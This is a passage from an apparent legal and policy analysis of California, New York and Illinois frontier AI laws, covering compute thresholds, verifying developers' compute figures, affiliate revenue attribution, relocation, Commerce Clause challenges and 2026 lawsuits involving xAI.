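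A developer that distills its own frontier model is still subject to the law, because training the teacher made it a frontier developer. It avoids just the duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report for the student. A company that has only distilled other firms' models has no frontier duties.

### Unfinished runs

The words "intends to use" matter most while training is under way. Suppose a developer plans to run its chips for 120 days at 10^24 operations a day, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The training run would pass the 10^26 threshold after day 100. In California and New York, the developer is a frontier developer from the first day, because it has begun training and intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold.

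Illinois probably also covers the developer from the first day, though less clearly than the other two states. Its definition leaves out intention, so a developer could argue that it is not a frontier developer until after day 100. But Illinois also covers a person who "initiates" the training of a frontier model. Nobody has used 10^26 operations when training starts, so that word would have no purpose unless it referred to the planned size of the run.

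If the developer cancels the run on day 80, it has used 8 × 10^25 operations and no longer intends to use more. It then seems to lose its covered status in California and New York, unless an earlier model keeps it covered, but the statutes do not expressly address cancelled runs.

A developer might also set its written plan at 95 days and decide later whether to continue. If the plan is genuine, the developer is not covered by the law until it decides to extend the run or passes the threshold. If it has already reserved chips and prepared data for 120 days, those records are good evidence that it intended the longer run. At most, this approach delays coverage by about three months.

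Even where the developer is covered from the start, it is less certain that the half-trained model counts as a frontier model. Incident reports concern a developer's "frontier models", and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that lost control of the model on day 50 might argue that no frontier model existed yet. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to starting the training "of a frontier model", which implies that a model can be a frontier model while it is still being trained.

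### Capability without training compute

A model can also perform better without extra training. If it has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it has an 88 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. A user who can reliably recognize the right answer, for example by running a program to see whether it works, gets most of that benefit. Letting the model write out a longer chain of reasoning can also help. Both methods use more computing power per answer, but neither adds to training compute.

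Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes this as one of several ways in which capability is moving from training to use. Another is connecting a model to tools and memory so that it can carry out long tasks. He suggests, as an illustration and not a measurement, that an ability which would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24, a hundredth as many, in one that uses more computation for each answer.

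The same paper cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use unusually large amounts of compute when the model generates answers. The state laws' aggregation clause partly covers the first three, at least where the developer trained the earlier model itself, but it doesn't cover the fourth.

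Relying on extra computing at the answering stage has practical limits. The developer pays for it with every question, which becomes expensive with millions of users. Models also usually learn to use long reasoning well through reinforcement learning, which counts toward the threshold. Ansari, like Bommasani and colleagues, would keep training thresholds as a first filter.

### How many models are over the threshold

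Epoch AI forecasts that more than 200 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2030. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer whose largest run took 2.5 × 10^25 operations would reach the threshold in about a year.

However, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a more recent post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes a statement by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to the statement, Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, and often considerably fewer, including reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, and that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

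The statement suggests that several models near the front of the field in 2026 may not legally be "frontier models", so releasing them would not require a transparency report. The laws could still cover Anthropic, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. More efficient training can bring a model below the threshold even if the developer isn't trying to avoid the law.

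There may never be an official count of a model's training compute. The laws don't require a public list of frontier models, and transparency reports don't have to state training compute. New York and Illinois will publish lists of registered developers, but not of their models. Both states can require extra information on the registration form, which could include compute figures, but only large frontier developers have to file one.

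### Checking a developer's figure

Ansari's paper on hardware found that compute rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. The state laws have the same weakness. An assessor with access to the right records can still check a reported figure, because the two ways of estimating compute use different evidence.

To apply the formula, the assessor needs the model's configuration, which gives the active parameters, and the training logs, which give the number of tokens processed. The hardware method requires chip-hours, chip types and the speed the chips actually reached. Cloud providers already collect much of this for billing. The two results should roughly agree. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the first stage of the worked example takes 50 million chip-hours and the reinforcement learning about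 21 million more. If a developer reports only the first stage but its bills show 71 million chip-hours for the project, it has to explain the difference. The extra hours may have a legitimate cause, such as abandoned experiments, so the assessor also needs a record of which saved model each run started from.

One provider's billing records, however, do not show what a developer ran with another provider or on its own machines. Power use can reveal a large computing site, but climate simulations and other heavy workloads also use a lot of power. Ansari found no published study of how often detection based on power use raises false alarms. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against a company trying to disguise its training. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, already count their own operations.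 Their makers designed these counters for debugging, not to resist tampering.

Better logs would help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies record every workload in a database, with details such as its GPU-hours (hours of chip use), chip type, model and data. The proposal is meant to verify how a company divides its computing between uses, not the total for one model. Dean and Larsen argue that added safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat, but an error of that size would still be three times the 2 percent margin in the worked example.

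Someone independent also has to examine the logs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify regular reports on how companies use their compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to training processes and compute allocation, and describes four levels of audit assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, an auditor can catch careless or inconsistent figures much more reliably than determined fraud.

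## Attributing revenue and control within a company group

A developer over the compute threshold must meet the full set of duties if it "together with its affiliates collectively had" more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Some summaries leave out the affiliates. For example, the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. A reader relying on that description could wrongly conclude that a subsidiary with no revenue is exempt from the full set of duties, even if its parent's revenue exceeds $500 million.

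### What counts as revenue

Gross revenue is income from sales before costs, so a lab that earns $600 million and spends $5 billion is over the threshold despite its losses. The laws do not limit the figure to AI products or to sales in the state, so a company with $30 million from AI and $480 million from advertising is also over the threshold. Money that investors pay for new shares is not revenue.

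None of the three laws defines "gross revenues", and the omission matters for companies near the threshold. Suppose a cloud provider sells customers $600 million of access to a lab's model and keeps $150 million. Under ordinary accounting rules, the lab records $600 million if it is the seller and the provider is only its agent. It records $450 million if the provider buys the access and resells it. The terms of the lab's contract with the provider could therefore decide whether the lab counts as large.

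Sales inside a group cause a similar problem. If a group sells $400 million of services to outsiders and one subsidiary also sells $200 million of computing to its parent, adding up each company's revenue gives $600 million. Consolidated accounts, which exclude internal sales, give $400 million. The word "collectively" fits either method, but the consolidated figure seems better because internal sales bring no money into the group.

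### Which owners' revenue counts

An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". If a lab that has trained a frontier model has $40 million in revenue of its own and its backer has $10 billion in revenue, the lab is large only if the backer is its affiliate.

| Arrangement | Does the backer's revenue count? |
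|---|---|
| The lab is the backer's wholly owned subsidiary | Yes |
| The backer spins off the lab but keeps 60 percent of the votes | Yes |
| The backer hands all its shares in the lab to its own scattered shareholders | Probably not |
| The lab is a joint venture in which the backer has 60 percent of the votes | Yes |
| The lab is a joint venture in which the backer and a partner have 50 percent each | Unsettled |
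| The backer is an investor with 30 percent of the votes | Unsettled |
| The backer is an investor with 14 percent of the shares and no votes | Probably not |

The affiliate rule blocks the simplest restructuring, which is to train the model in a subsidiary with no sales. Adding holding companies between parent and subsidiary changes nothing, because indirect control also counts. The rule also covers sister companies. If an investment fund controls both a lab and a supermarket chain with $600 million in sales, the lab counts as large even if the two companies never deal with each other.

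However, the rule attributes only revenue. The subsidiary that trained the model is still the developer, so it is responsible for the framework and any fines. If it has few assets, a state may struggle to collect those fines, because courts make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts only in exceptional cases. The rule also doesn't add together the computing that affiliates use, so if two subsidiaries each do part of a frontier model's training run, neither might count as a frontier developer.

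In New York and Illinois, an Attorney General could use the "acting in concert" wording to address both problems by treating a parent and its subsidiaries as one developer if they planned the training together. California's chapter lacks those words, but the Legislature instructed courts in the act to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. That instruction would help the state argue that a group cannot split one training run between two of its companies.

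In a typical spin-off, a parent distributes its shares in a subsidiary to its own shareholders. Both companies start with the same owners, but thousands of unconnected shareholders don't usually amount to common control. The companies would still be under common control if a founder held a majority of the votes in both. A group can therefore shed the heavier duties under the statutes by spinning off its lab, provided it gives up control. A right to appoint most of the lab's directors, or an option to buy the lab back cheaply, would be evidence that it has kept control.

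Coverage also depends on which company trained the model. If a subsidiary trained it and the group spins that subsidiary off, the subsidiary remains a frontier developer. If the parent trained it and transfers only the weights to a new company, the new company has not trained a frontier model and may have no duties under these laws until it does. In California and New York, the parent is still a person who "has trained" a frontier model, but it no longer controls the model's release.

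New York and Illinois list joint ventures among the persons who can be developers. A partner with a clear majority of the votes controls the venture. In an equal venture, each partner can block decisions but neither can impose one. On a narrow reading of "control", nobody controls an equal venture, so one without sales would not be a large developer even if its two owners each had $10 billion in revenue. On a broader reading, both partners control it jointly. In New York and Illinois, an assessor may not have to choose between these readings, because partners whose staff run the training together could themselves be a group acting in concert, and their own revenue would then count.

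**Minority investors.** The hardest cases concern investors with less than half of the votes, because none of the three laws defines "control". Other bodies of law set very different standards:

- Rule 405 under the federal Securities Act defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or otherwise.
- Delaware corporate law, since a 2025 amendment, generally requires at least a third of the votes before a minority shareholder can count as controlling.
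- Insurance laws usually presume control from 10 percent of the votes.

An investor with 30 percent of a lab's votes would presumptively control it under the insurance standard but generally not under Delaware's. Rule 405 is probably the best guide, since its definition of "affiliate" is almost identical to the one in the state laws. Under Rule 405, control depends on facts such as who appoints the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive and who approves a large training run. An investor that supplies most of a lab's chips has influence, but would rarely have control without rights of that kind.

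New York's new office could settle the question for that state, because its power to write rules implementing the law probably lets it define "control". The California and Illinois acts give their agencies no comparable general power.

Anthropic's two largest corporate investors, Amazon and Google, own large stakes that would carry little voting power after its stock market listing. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Google held about 14 percent, with a contractual cap on its stake. It put Amazon's undisclosed share in the mid-to-high teens, based on estimates from public filings. Anthropic's stock market filing later projected that, after the listing, Amazon would own 14.7 percent of the capital stock and Google 13.7 percent, in a class of shares that generally carries no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). An entity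 called Founder LLC would have 50.1 percent of the voting power.

On those figures, neither Amazon nor Google appears to control Anthropic, unless contracts give them powers that their shares do not. Anthropic's status is the same either way, because its own revenue is far above $500 million. But a young lab with the same ownership structure and $40 million in sales would owe only the basic duties if its investors did not control it, even if they were two of the world's richest companies.

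### Acquisitions and the SpaceX group

Buying a lab has the opposite effect to spinning one off, because the buyer's revenue then counts toward the revenue test. The AI developer xAI, which trained Grok 3, has been part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX since February 2026, according to the International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...* (2026). The billions of dollars SpaceX earns each year from launches and satellite internet therefore all count. Whether xAI remains a separate subsidiary or SpaceX runs it as a division affects only which company is the developer.

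The deal probably did not change xAI's class. xAI had bought the social network X in 2025, so X's advertising sales already counted. Elon Musk also led both xAI and SpaceX before the deal. If he controlled both, they were already affiliates.

SpaceX has also bought the coding tool Cursor, which it had renamed Grok Build by early December (DevOps.com, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...*, 2026). Cursor's sales add to a total that was already far over the threshold, so the purchase matters more for Cursor's own status. If the company behind Cursor trains a frontier model, it will be a large frontier developer regardless of its own revenue. It remains outside the laws if it only builds on other companies' models, because its parent's revenue does not make it a frontier developer.

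The statutes do not specify when two companies must be affiliates for their revenue to be combined. The definition of an affiliate is in the present tense, so the most natural reading is to count the previous year's revenue of the developer's current affiliates. On that reading, SpaceX's 2025 revenue counted toward xAI's total as soon as the deal closed, and a spin-off removes the former parent's revenue just as quickly. The alternative, counting only companies that were affiliates during the previous year, would delay both effects.

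### When large status begins and ends

A lab that grows past $500 million through its own sales becomes a large frontier developer only at the start of the next calendar year. If its revenue for 2027 passes that figure in November, it owes only the basic duties until January 1, 2028. From that day it must have a framework in all three states and current registrations in New York and Illinois if it operates a frontier model there. Only the Illinois audit has a grace period, which lasts 90 days and ends on March 31, 2028.

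This delay favors fast-growing companies. A lab with $100 million in revenue in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would owe only the basic duties throughout 2027. If its revenue then fell to $450 million in 2028, it would still count as large until the end of that year. If its revenue later recovered, it would probably get no second grace period in Illinois, because the 90 days run from when a developer "first qualifies".

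An acquisition can make a lab large sooner. If a group with $2 billion in 2026 revenue buys the lab on July 1, 2027, then on the present-day reading the lab becomes large that day. Its 90 days would end on September 29, but the audit duty would begin on January 1, 2028, the earliest date the Illinois law allows.

A lab close to the revenue threshold may not know whether it counts as a large developer when the duties begin. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened registration and that large developers must register by January 1, 2027. Whether a developer is large depends on its 2026 revenue, but that year ends only the day before the deadline, and companies usually need weeks to close their accounts. Companies whose financial year differs from the calendar year must also recalculate their revenue for the calendar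 year.

A lab could exploit the annual test by moving revenue across the new year. Delaying $5 million of sales from December to January would reduce annual revenue from $503 million to $498 million and postpone the heavier duties by a year. But accounting rules generally count revenue when a service is delivered, so the lab would have to delay the service as well as the invoice. A company that is still growing would gain only one year.

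### Well-funded labs with little revenue

The revenue test misses labs funded by investors rather than sales. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a $32 billion valuation with no product on sale. Thinking Machines Lab, led by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion that year before releasing its first product. Alphabet and Nvidia have invested in Safe Superintelligence, but an investor's revenue would count toward the lab's total only if that investor controlled the lab.

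Such sums are large compared with the cost of crossing the compute threshold. Performing 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second and cost an illustrative $2 an hour. At that price, $2 billion would pay for 14 training runs of that size. This does not show that either company has trained a frontier model. If one has, only the basic duties apply to it while its revenue stays low, and the main civil penalties do not.

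California lawmakers knowingly chose this result. The bill they were considering in early July 2025 had no revenue test and covered anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, proposed a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". At that stage the bill also required the Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal if "less well-resourced developers" turned out to pose substantial catastrophic risk. A revenue test treats a startup with little revenue as short of resources, even if it has $2 billion in the bank.

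The state could still correct this. Each year, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions and consider whether "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" companies. The department took public comments until June 1, 2026, and could propose counting money raised or spending on computing, as New York's original law did. Outsiders can often check funding more easily than revenue, since private companies tend to announce large investments but rarely publish their accounts. But money raised three years ago may be gone, so a funding test would need to consider what the company still has.

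### What the ownership lists reveal

In principle, the disclosure statements that large frontier developers file in New York and Illinois should help an assessor identify affiliates. If the developer or its ultimate parent is a private company, the developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of it or did so at any time in the preceding five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer must list only those who currently own at least 50 percent. The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out these rules for New York, and the Illinois wording is nearly identical.

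Because the ownership threshold is higher for public companies, the list leaves out the owners whose position is hardest to judge. A shareholder with 40 percent of a public company may well control it but would not appear. An assessor can usually find such shareholders in the company's filings with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, which must give more detail about ownership.

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) and went public on November 19 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). If it had stayed private, its first disclosure statement would have had to name Amazon, Google and any other holder of 5 percent. As a public company, it seems at first to need to list only holders of 50 percent, which would include neither Amazon nor Google.

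Founder LLC complicates that conclusion because its projected 50.1 percent is a share of the votes, and the statutes don't say whether a 50 percent "interest" means votes or capital. If only capital counts, Anthropic's list could be empty. Founder LLC might also be Anthropic's "ultimate parent", since it would have most of the votes. The 5 percent list applies when either the developer or its ultimate parent is private, and a limited liability company of this kind normally is, so Anthropic would then still have to name Amazon and Google. The states' forms could resolve the point, because both agencies may decide what further information to require.

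The same wording makes it unclear which owners a private lab with a public parent must name. If the parent owns 70 percent and a venture fund owns 30 percent, the rule for private companies requires the lab to name both, but the rule for public parents requires it to name only the parent. Filing the longer list would satisfy both rules.

### Universities and Empire AI

New York's exemption for academic research matters because a university that trained a frontier model could otherwise have enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer. A private university with a hospital, for example, may take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, patients and grants.

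The exemption covers only accredited colleges and universities in New York State, so a Massachusetts university whose model operates in New York cannot use it. If a company and a university train a model together, the university's part may be exempt as academic research, but the company is still subject to the law. The exemption also does not cover a startup founded by an academic who has left a university.

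A company could try to distance itself further from training by paying a university to train a model and then licensing it. The company would not have trained the model, and the university would argue that it was doing research. Even in theory, this works only if the research is genuinely academic. A contract that lets the company choose the training data and set the schedule, and gives it the exclusive right to sell the model, would suggest a commercial project and might also show that the two were acting in concert.

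Public universities in New York and Illinois could also argue that the law does not cover them at all, even for work that is not academic research. Each state's definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that everything on the list is nongovernmental. The argument is uncertain because the list also includes corporations, and some public universities are legally corporations.

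Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutions that share a computing center, has a broader exemption. The text published by the New York State Senate exempts the consortium and a related institute without limiting the exemption to academic research. It does not mention the consortium's members or users, so a private research institute or company that trained a frontier model on Empire AI's computers would need another ground for exemption.

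Few universities are likely to test these limits soon, because a cluster of 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to perform 10^26 operations at the chip speed used above.

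## Testing whether relocation takes a model out of a law

A developer whose group earns well over $500 million a year could try to relocate instead of restructuring. It can move its headquarters, staff, training runs and users. Moving only the headquarters achieves almost nothing in any of the three states. A developer that moves all four has a clear way out of New York's law, but only an arguable way out of Illinois's and California's.

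### Territorial wording

New York's article applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", according to the New York State Senate's text. The test depends on the model's links to the state, not the company's. Any one of the three links is enough to meet the test, so a developer has to end all three to take a model out of the law. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The article does not define "developed" or "operating".

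The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed mentions territory only in its registration rule, where the wording is similar. A developer with no presence in the state could argue that this rule shows whom the whole act is meant to cover. The Attorney General could answer that lawmakers put a territorial limit in one section and deliberately left it out of the others.

The lack of a territorial limit in California's act, SB 53, appears deliberate. The bill's official digest describes an older state law on training data that covers systems "made publicly available to Californians". The drafters therefore had an example of a limit based on users and did not copy it. Morrison Foerster concludes that SB 53 "may have extraterritorial application".

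A state's reach is limited even when the clause is missing. California's courts presume that a statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to, as the state's Supreme Court did in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court similarly asked whether the events in dispute happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. A Texas developer would have a strong defense if it had no staff, servers or users in either state, but a weak one if it had two million subscribers in California.

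| What leaves the state | New York | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters only | No change | No change | No change |
| All staff, but not users | Law still applies | All duties remain, though whistleblower protections may not | Same as Illinois |
| Training runs only | No change if staff or users remain | Same as New York | No change |
| Users only | Law still applies if staff or servers remain | Registration still due if staff or servers remain | Law still applies to a developer with operations there |
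| All four | Law no longer applies | Registration ends; other duties uncertain | Uncertain |

### Moving the company but keeping the customers

The registration forms show that the location of a developer's headquarters matters little. New York and Illinois both require the address of the developer's principal place of business and, separately, the address of each office in the state, which implies that some registrants have their headquarters elsewhere. If a company moves from San Francisco to Austin and keeps selling access nationwide, only its principal address changes on those two forms. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) treats any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states as subject to the laws. That is a fair prediction for companies that sell there, although only New York's text comes close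 to containing a test based on user access.

Where a developer's staff work matters more than where it has its headquarters. Suppose a developer trains its model in Texas and blocks every user in New York, but 40 engineers in Manhattan prepare the training data. The engineers develop the model partly in New York, so blocking users there doesn't take the model out of the state's law. Moving the engineers to another state would help only if the developer also kept the block.

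Moving staff out of California or Illinois could affect their whistleblower protection, because neither state's act specifies where protected employees must work. Courts presume that a state's law doesn't apply outside the state, so a safety team that moves from California to Texas may lose that protection, even though California still requires a framework and incident reports from its employer. An assessor who learns that a company has relocated only its safety team should ask the company why it did so.

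Developers can move training runs more easily than anything else, but doing so gains them the least because all three laws count computing operations wherever the chips are. A run's location matters only if nobody in the state uses or works on the model.

New York's clause applies model by model, so a developer could keep some of its internal models outside the law. Suppose a large developer sells model A nationwide and trains a stronger model, B, in Texas for its researchers there. New York's article covers A but not B, so the developer need not send New York its quarterly summary of the risks from using B internally. But if a researcher logs in to B from a New York office, B is arguably operating partly in the state, and the article would then cover it. California's duty to send such summaries has no territorial exception, so a developer with operations in California would still have to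 send that state one for B.

### Withdrawing from all three states

A developer could also block users in these states. By the Census Bureau's 2024 estimates, California has 39.4 million residents, New York 19.9 million and Illinois 12.7 million. Together they have 72 million of the country's 340 million people, or about 21 percent.

A developer with $500 million in revenue, all from American customers spread evenly by population, would lose about $106 million a year if it stopped selling in the three states. That is more than six times the $16 million maximum penalty in the earlier New York example of a developer that files nothing for a year. The loss would probably be larger, because the three states produce about a quarter of the country's economic output and many technology companies have offices there.

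Leaving only Illinois to avoid the audit looks cheaper, at about $19 million. The developer would escape registration and its fee, but it would still need a court to accept that the audit duty applies only within Illinois, because the audit rule is in a part of the act with no territorial wording.

Leaving all three states can also take a developer below the revenue threshold. A developer with $600 million in evenly spread American revenue would fall to about $473 million if it left for a full year, and from the following January it would no longer be a large frontier developer in any of them. On the same assumptions, this would work for any developer with revenue up to about $634 million. A developer that then returned would owe only the basic duties until its revenue for a full calendar year passed the threshold again.

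Users can get around a geographic block with a virtual private network, which hides a device's location and can make a user in Chicago appear to be in Indianapolis. A developer that refuses New York billing addresses, filters internet addresses and closes accounts that get past these checks can reasonably argue that it has not made the model available there. It has more trouble arguing that the model is not "operating" there, because that word does not depend on what the developer intended. An assessor should give little weight to a ban on New York use in the terms of service if the developer does nothing to enforce it.

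Developers of open-weight models can hardly withdraw them, because anyone can copy the weights once they are online. They can still refuse to license them, however. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in 2024, it refused to license the image-processing versions to people and companies in the European Union. The restriction did not apply to people who only used a product containing one of those models.

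### Customers elsewhere who serve residents

Meta needed that exception because models usually reach the public through other businesses. A Texas developer might block New York users but sell access to an Ohio airline whose booking assistant answers New Yorkers. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) warn in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that New York's law could reach such a developer even if it never signs a contract with anyone in the state. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. They were writing about the bill before it was amended, but the amended version kept the territorial wording that worried them.

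The developer has one good argument based on the text. The affiliate rule expressly covers indirect control, but the definition of "deploy" does not mention indirect supply, so "deploy" could be read to cover only direct supply. On that reading, the developer has deployed its model to the airline, in Ohio, and the passengers are the airline's users.

This argument probably fails for most of New York's duties, because the clause covers models "operating" in the state, whoever operates them, and a model that answers a passenger in Buffalo arguably operates there. The registration rules in New York and Illinois, however, depend on whether the developer itself develops, deploys or operates a model in the state. A developer that reaches New Yorkers only through the airline could therefore owe New York a transparency report and incident reports without having to register.

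To close off this route, a developer would have to forbid its business customers to serve residents of the three states and check that they comply. National retailers, banks and airlines are unlikely to accept that term. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects developers of advanced models to operate in the three states and nationwide anyway, and describes the result as a de facto national standard.

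### The Commerce Clause dispute

A developer that cannot practically escape a state's law may argue that the law exceeds the state's power. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts infer from this a limit on state laws even where Congress has not acted. Under this limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses, burden interstate commerce in a way that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits, or control commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders. The frontier laws treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so the dispute is about whether they burden interstate commerce too heavily or control commerce outside the state.

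The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling meat from pigs kept in cruel confinement, although nearly all the pigs lived in other states. The Court refused to treat a state law as invalid merely because it changes how businesses behave elsewhere. Perault and Ramaswamy recount that farmers could also choose whether to change all their operations, set aside some of them for California, or stop selling there.

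Opponents of the state laws think AI differs from pork. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, Frazier (2025) argued that a farmer can supply one state differently but an AI company cannot train a separate model for each. His shorter version of the argument, *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, contrasts the modest cost of new pig pens with the billion-dollar cost of a second training run. Even at the illustrative chip price used earlier, fifty training runs at the threshold, one for each state, would cost about $7 billion. On this view, one state's training rules would shape the model that everyone else receives, and people in Texas would live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out.

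Perault and Ramaswamy add that many AI developers lack the options pork producers have. Developers cannot reliably leave a state, because they don't control where others use their models. They cannot split their operations, because a safety protocol describes the model everywhere. They also cannot easily pass the cost to customers in the regulating state when many people use the product for free. Perault and Ramaswamy see little local benefit to weigh against these burdens, because a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still release something harmful.

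The case law gives developers some support for a challenge. Five justices in *Ross* thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The challenge failed partly because one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, believed that judges cannot weigh economic costs against a moral benefit such as animal welfare. A court might find public safety easier to weigh. In 2025, a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside the state.

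The states' best reply is that their laws require disclosure and do not dictate training. None of the three acts prescribes training data, a method, a schedule or a level of safety that a model must reach. One document, written to the strictest wording, can serve all three states, so developers would not need fifty training runs to comply. Frazier himself would let states "specify disclosure obligations in particular contexts". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

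The opponents' case is also weaker because the law has changed since they made it. Perault and Ramaswamy attacked a New York bill that prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Their most alarming example was a New York lawsuit that kept a Washington developer's open model from the whole country. The March 2026 amendment removed the prohibition on releasing such models. Their concern for small companies also has less force against the enacted laws, which reserve the most expensive duties for large frontier developers.

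Disclosure requirements also affect conduct, though. A large developer must follow its own framework, so a promise to delay release until certain tests are complete applies in Texas as well as New York. But the developer chose the promise and can change it if it publishes its reasons. The Illinois audit is harder to defend on this ground, because an outsider examines the company's nationwide practices at the company's expense, even if it has few customers in Illinois.

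After *Ross*, the states have the stronger argument when a developer sells within their borders. Their argument is weakest when California or Illinois pursues a developer with no users, staff or servers in the state. In that situation, a court could also avoid the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly.

Each side's constitutional argument can be used against it in a dispute over whether the law still covers a developer. A developer that tells a court it cannot leave New York will struggle to convince the regulator that it has left. An Attorney General who defends the law by arguing that companies can stop selling in the state gives some support to a company that has stopped and says the law no longer covers it.

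### Court cases in 2026

The lawsuits that come closest to testing this all involve xAI, and none of them targets the three frontier laws. On April 9, 2026, xAI challenged Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. It claimed, among other things, that the law violated the Commerce Clause by regulating out-of-state actors, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The federal government asked to join the case on April 24, the first time it had directly entered a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The Justice Department instead alleged that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

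Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The repeal left the court little reason to decide the commerce claim. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that lawmakers had been working on a replacement that relied more on transparency and disclosure, the same kinds of duty that the frontier laws impose.

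xAI's suit against California's training-data law bears more directly on SB 53, because that law also compels a developer to publish information. A district court refused to suspend it while the case proceeds, and by spring 2026 xAI had taken the dispute to the federal appeals court that covers California, Jenner & Block report. A ruling there on how far a state can compel AI developers to disclose information could affect transparency reports, whatever happens to the Commerce Clause argument.

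In the third case, xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate nude images of people, relying on the First Amendment, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the judge refused to block the law. *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page in AI Challenge Watch's online tracker of such cases, gives the main reasons as xAI's three-month delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. By early December 2026, more than eight months had passed since New York amended its law and five since Illinois enacted its own. A developer that now asks for an emergency order before January 1 can expect a similar objection about delay.

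Congress could end the dispute by overriding the state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft House bill that would override them for three years.

### Threats, claims and actual moves

Companies and their investors have often warned that regulation will drive AI development away. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, and warned that it could push engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, replied that leaving would make no difference because the bill was not limited to companies with headquarters in California. OpenAI made its prediction while lobbying and did not announce a move in its letter. Perault and Ramaswamy's essay is also advocacy, but they argue that developers cannot escape by leaving.

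Some companies in the industry have moved. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas. He cited a state law on gender identity in schools, so the move is not evidence of companies leaving to avoid AI regulation. It also would not have removed Grok from SB 53's coverage, because Grok remained available to Californians.

Large developers' responses to the three laws look more like accommodation than avoidance. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, and on the day the Illinois House passed it, the company released a governance framework designed to match the requirements of all three states, according to Crowell & Moring. xAI has instead challenged state AI laws in court. In none of these cases did a developer relocate, or withhold a model from a state, because of SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

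Such a case may already exist, or may yet occur, since two of the laws have not taken effect. Companies have kept products out of a state before, notably Illinois, because of its biometric privacy law. People in an affected state would notice a block on users within hours. But a developer could keep an internal model away from its New York staff without leaving a public trace, and an assessor would need the model's access logs to find out.

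## Deciding which models and releases trigger duties

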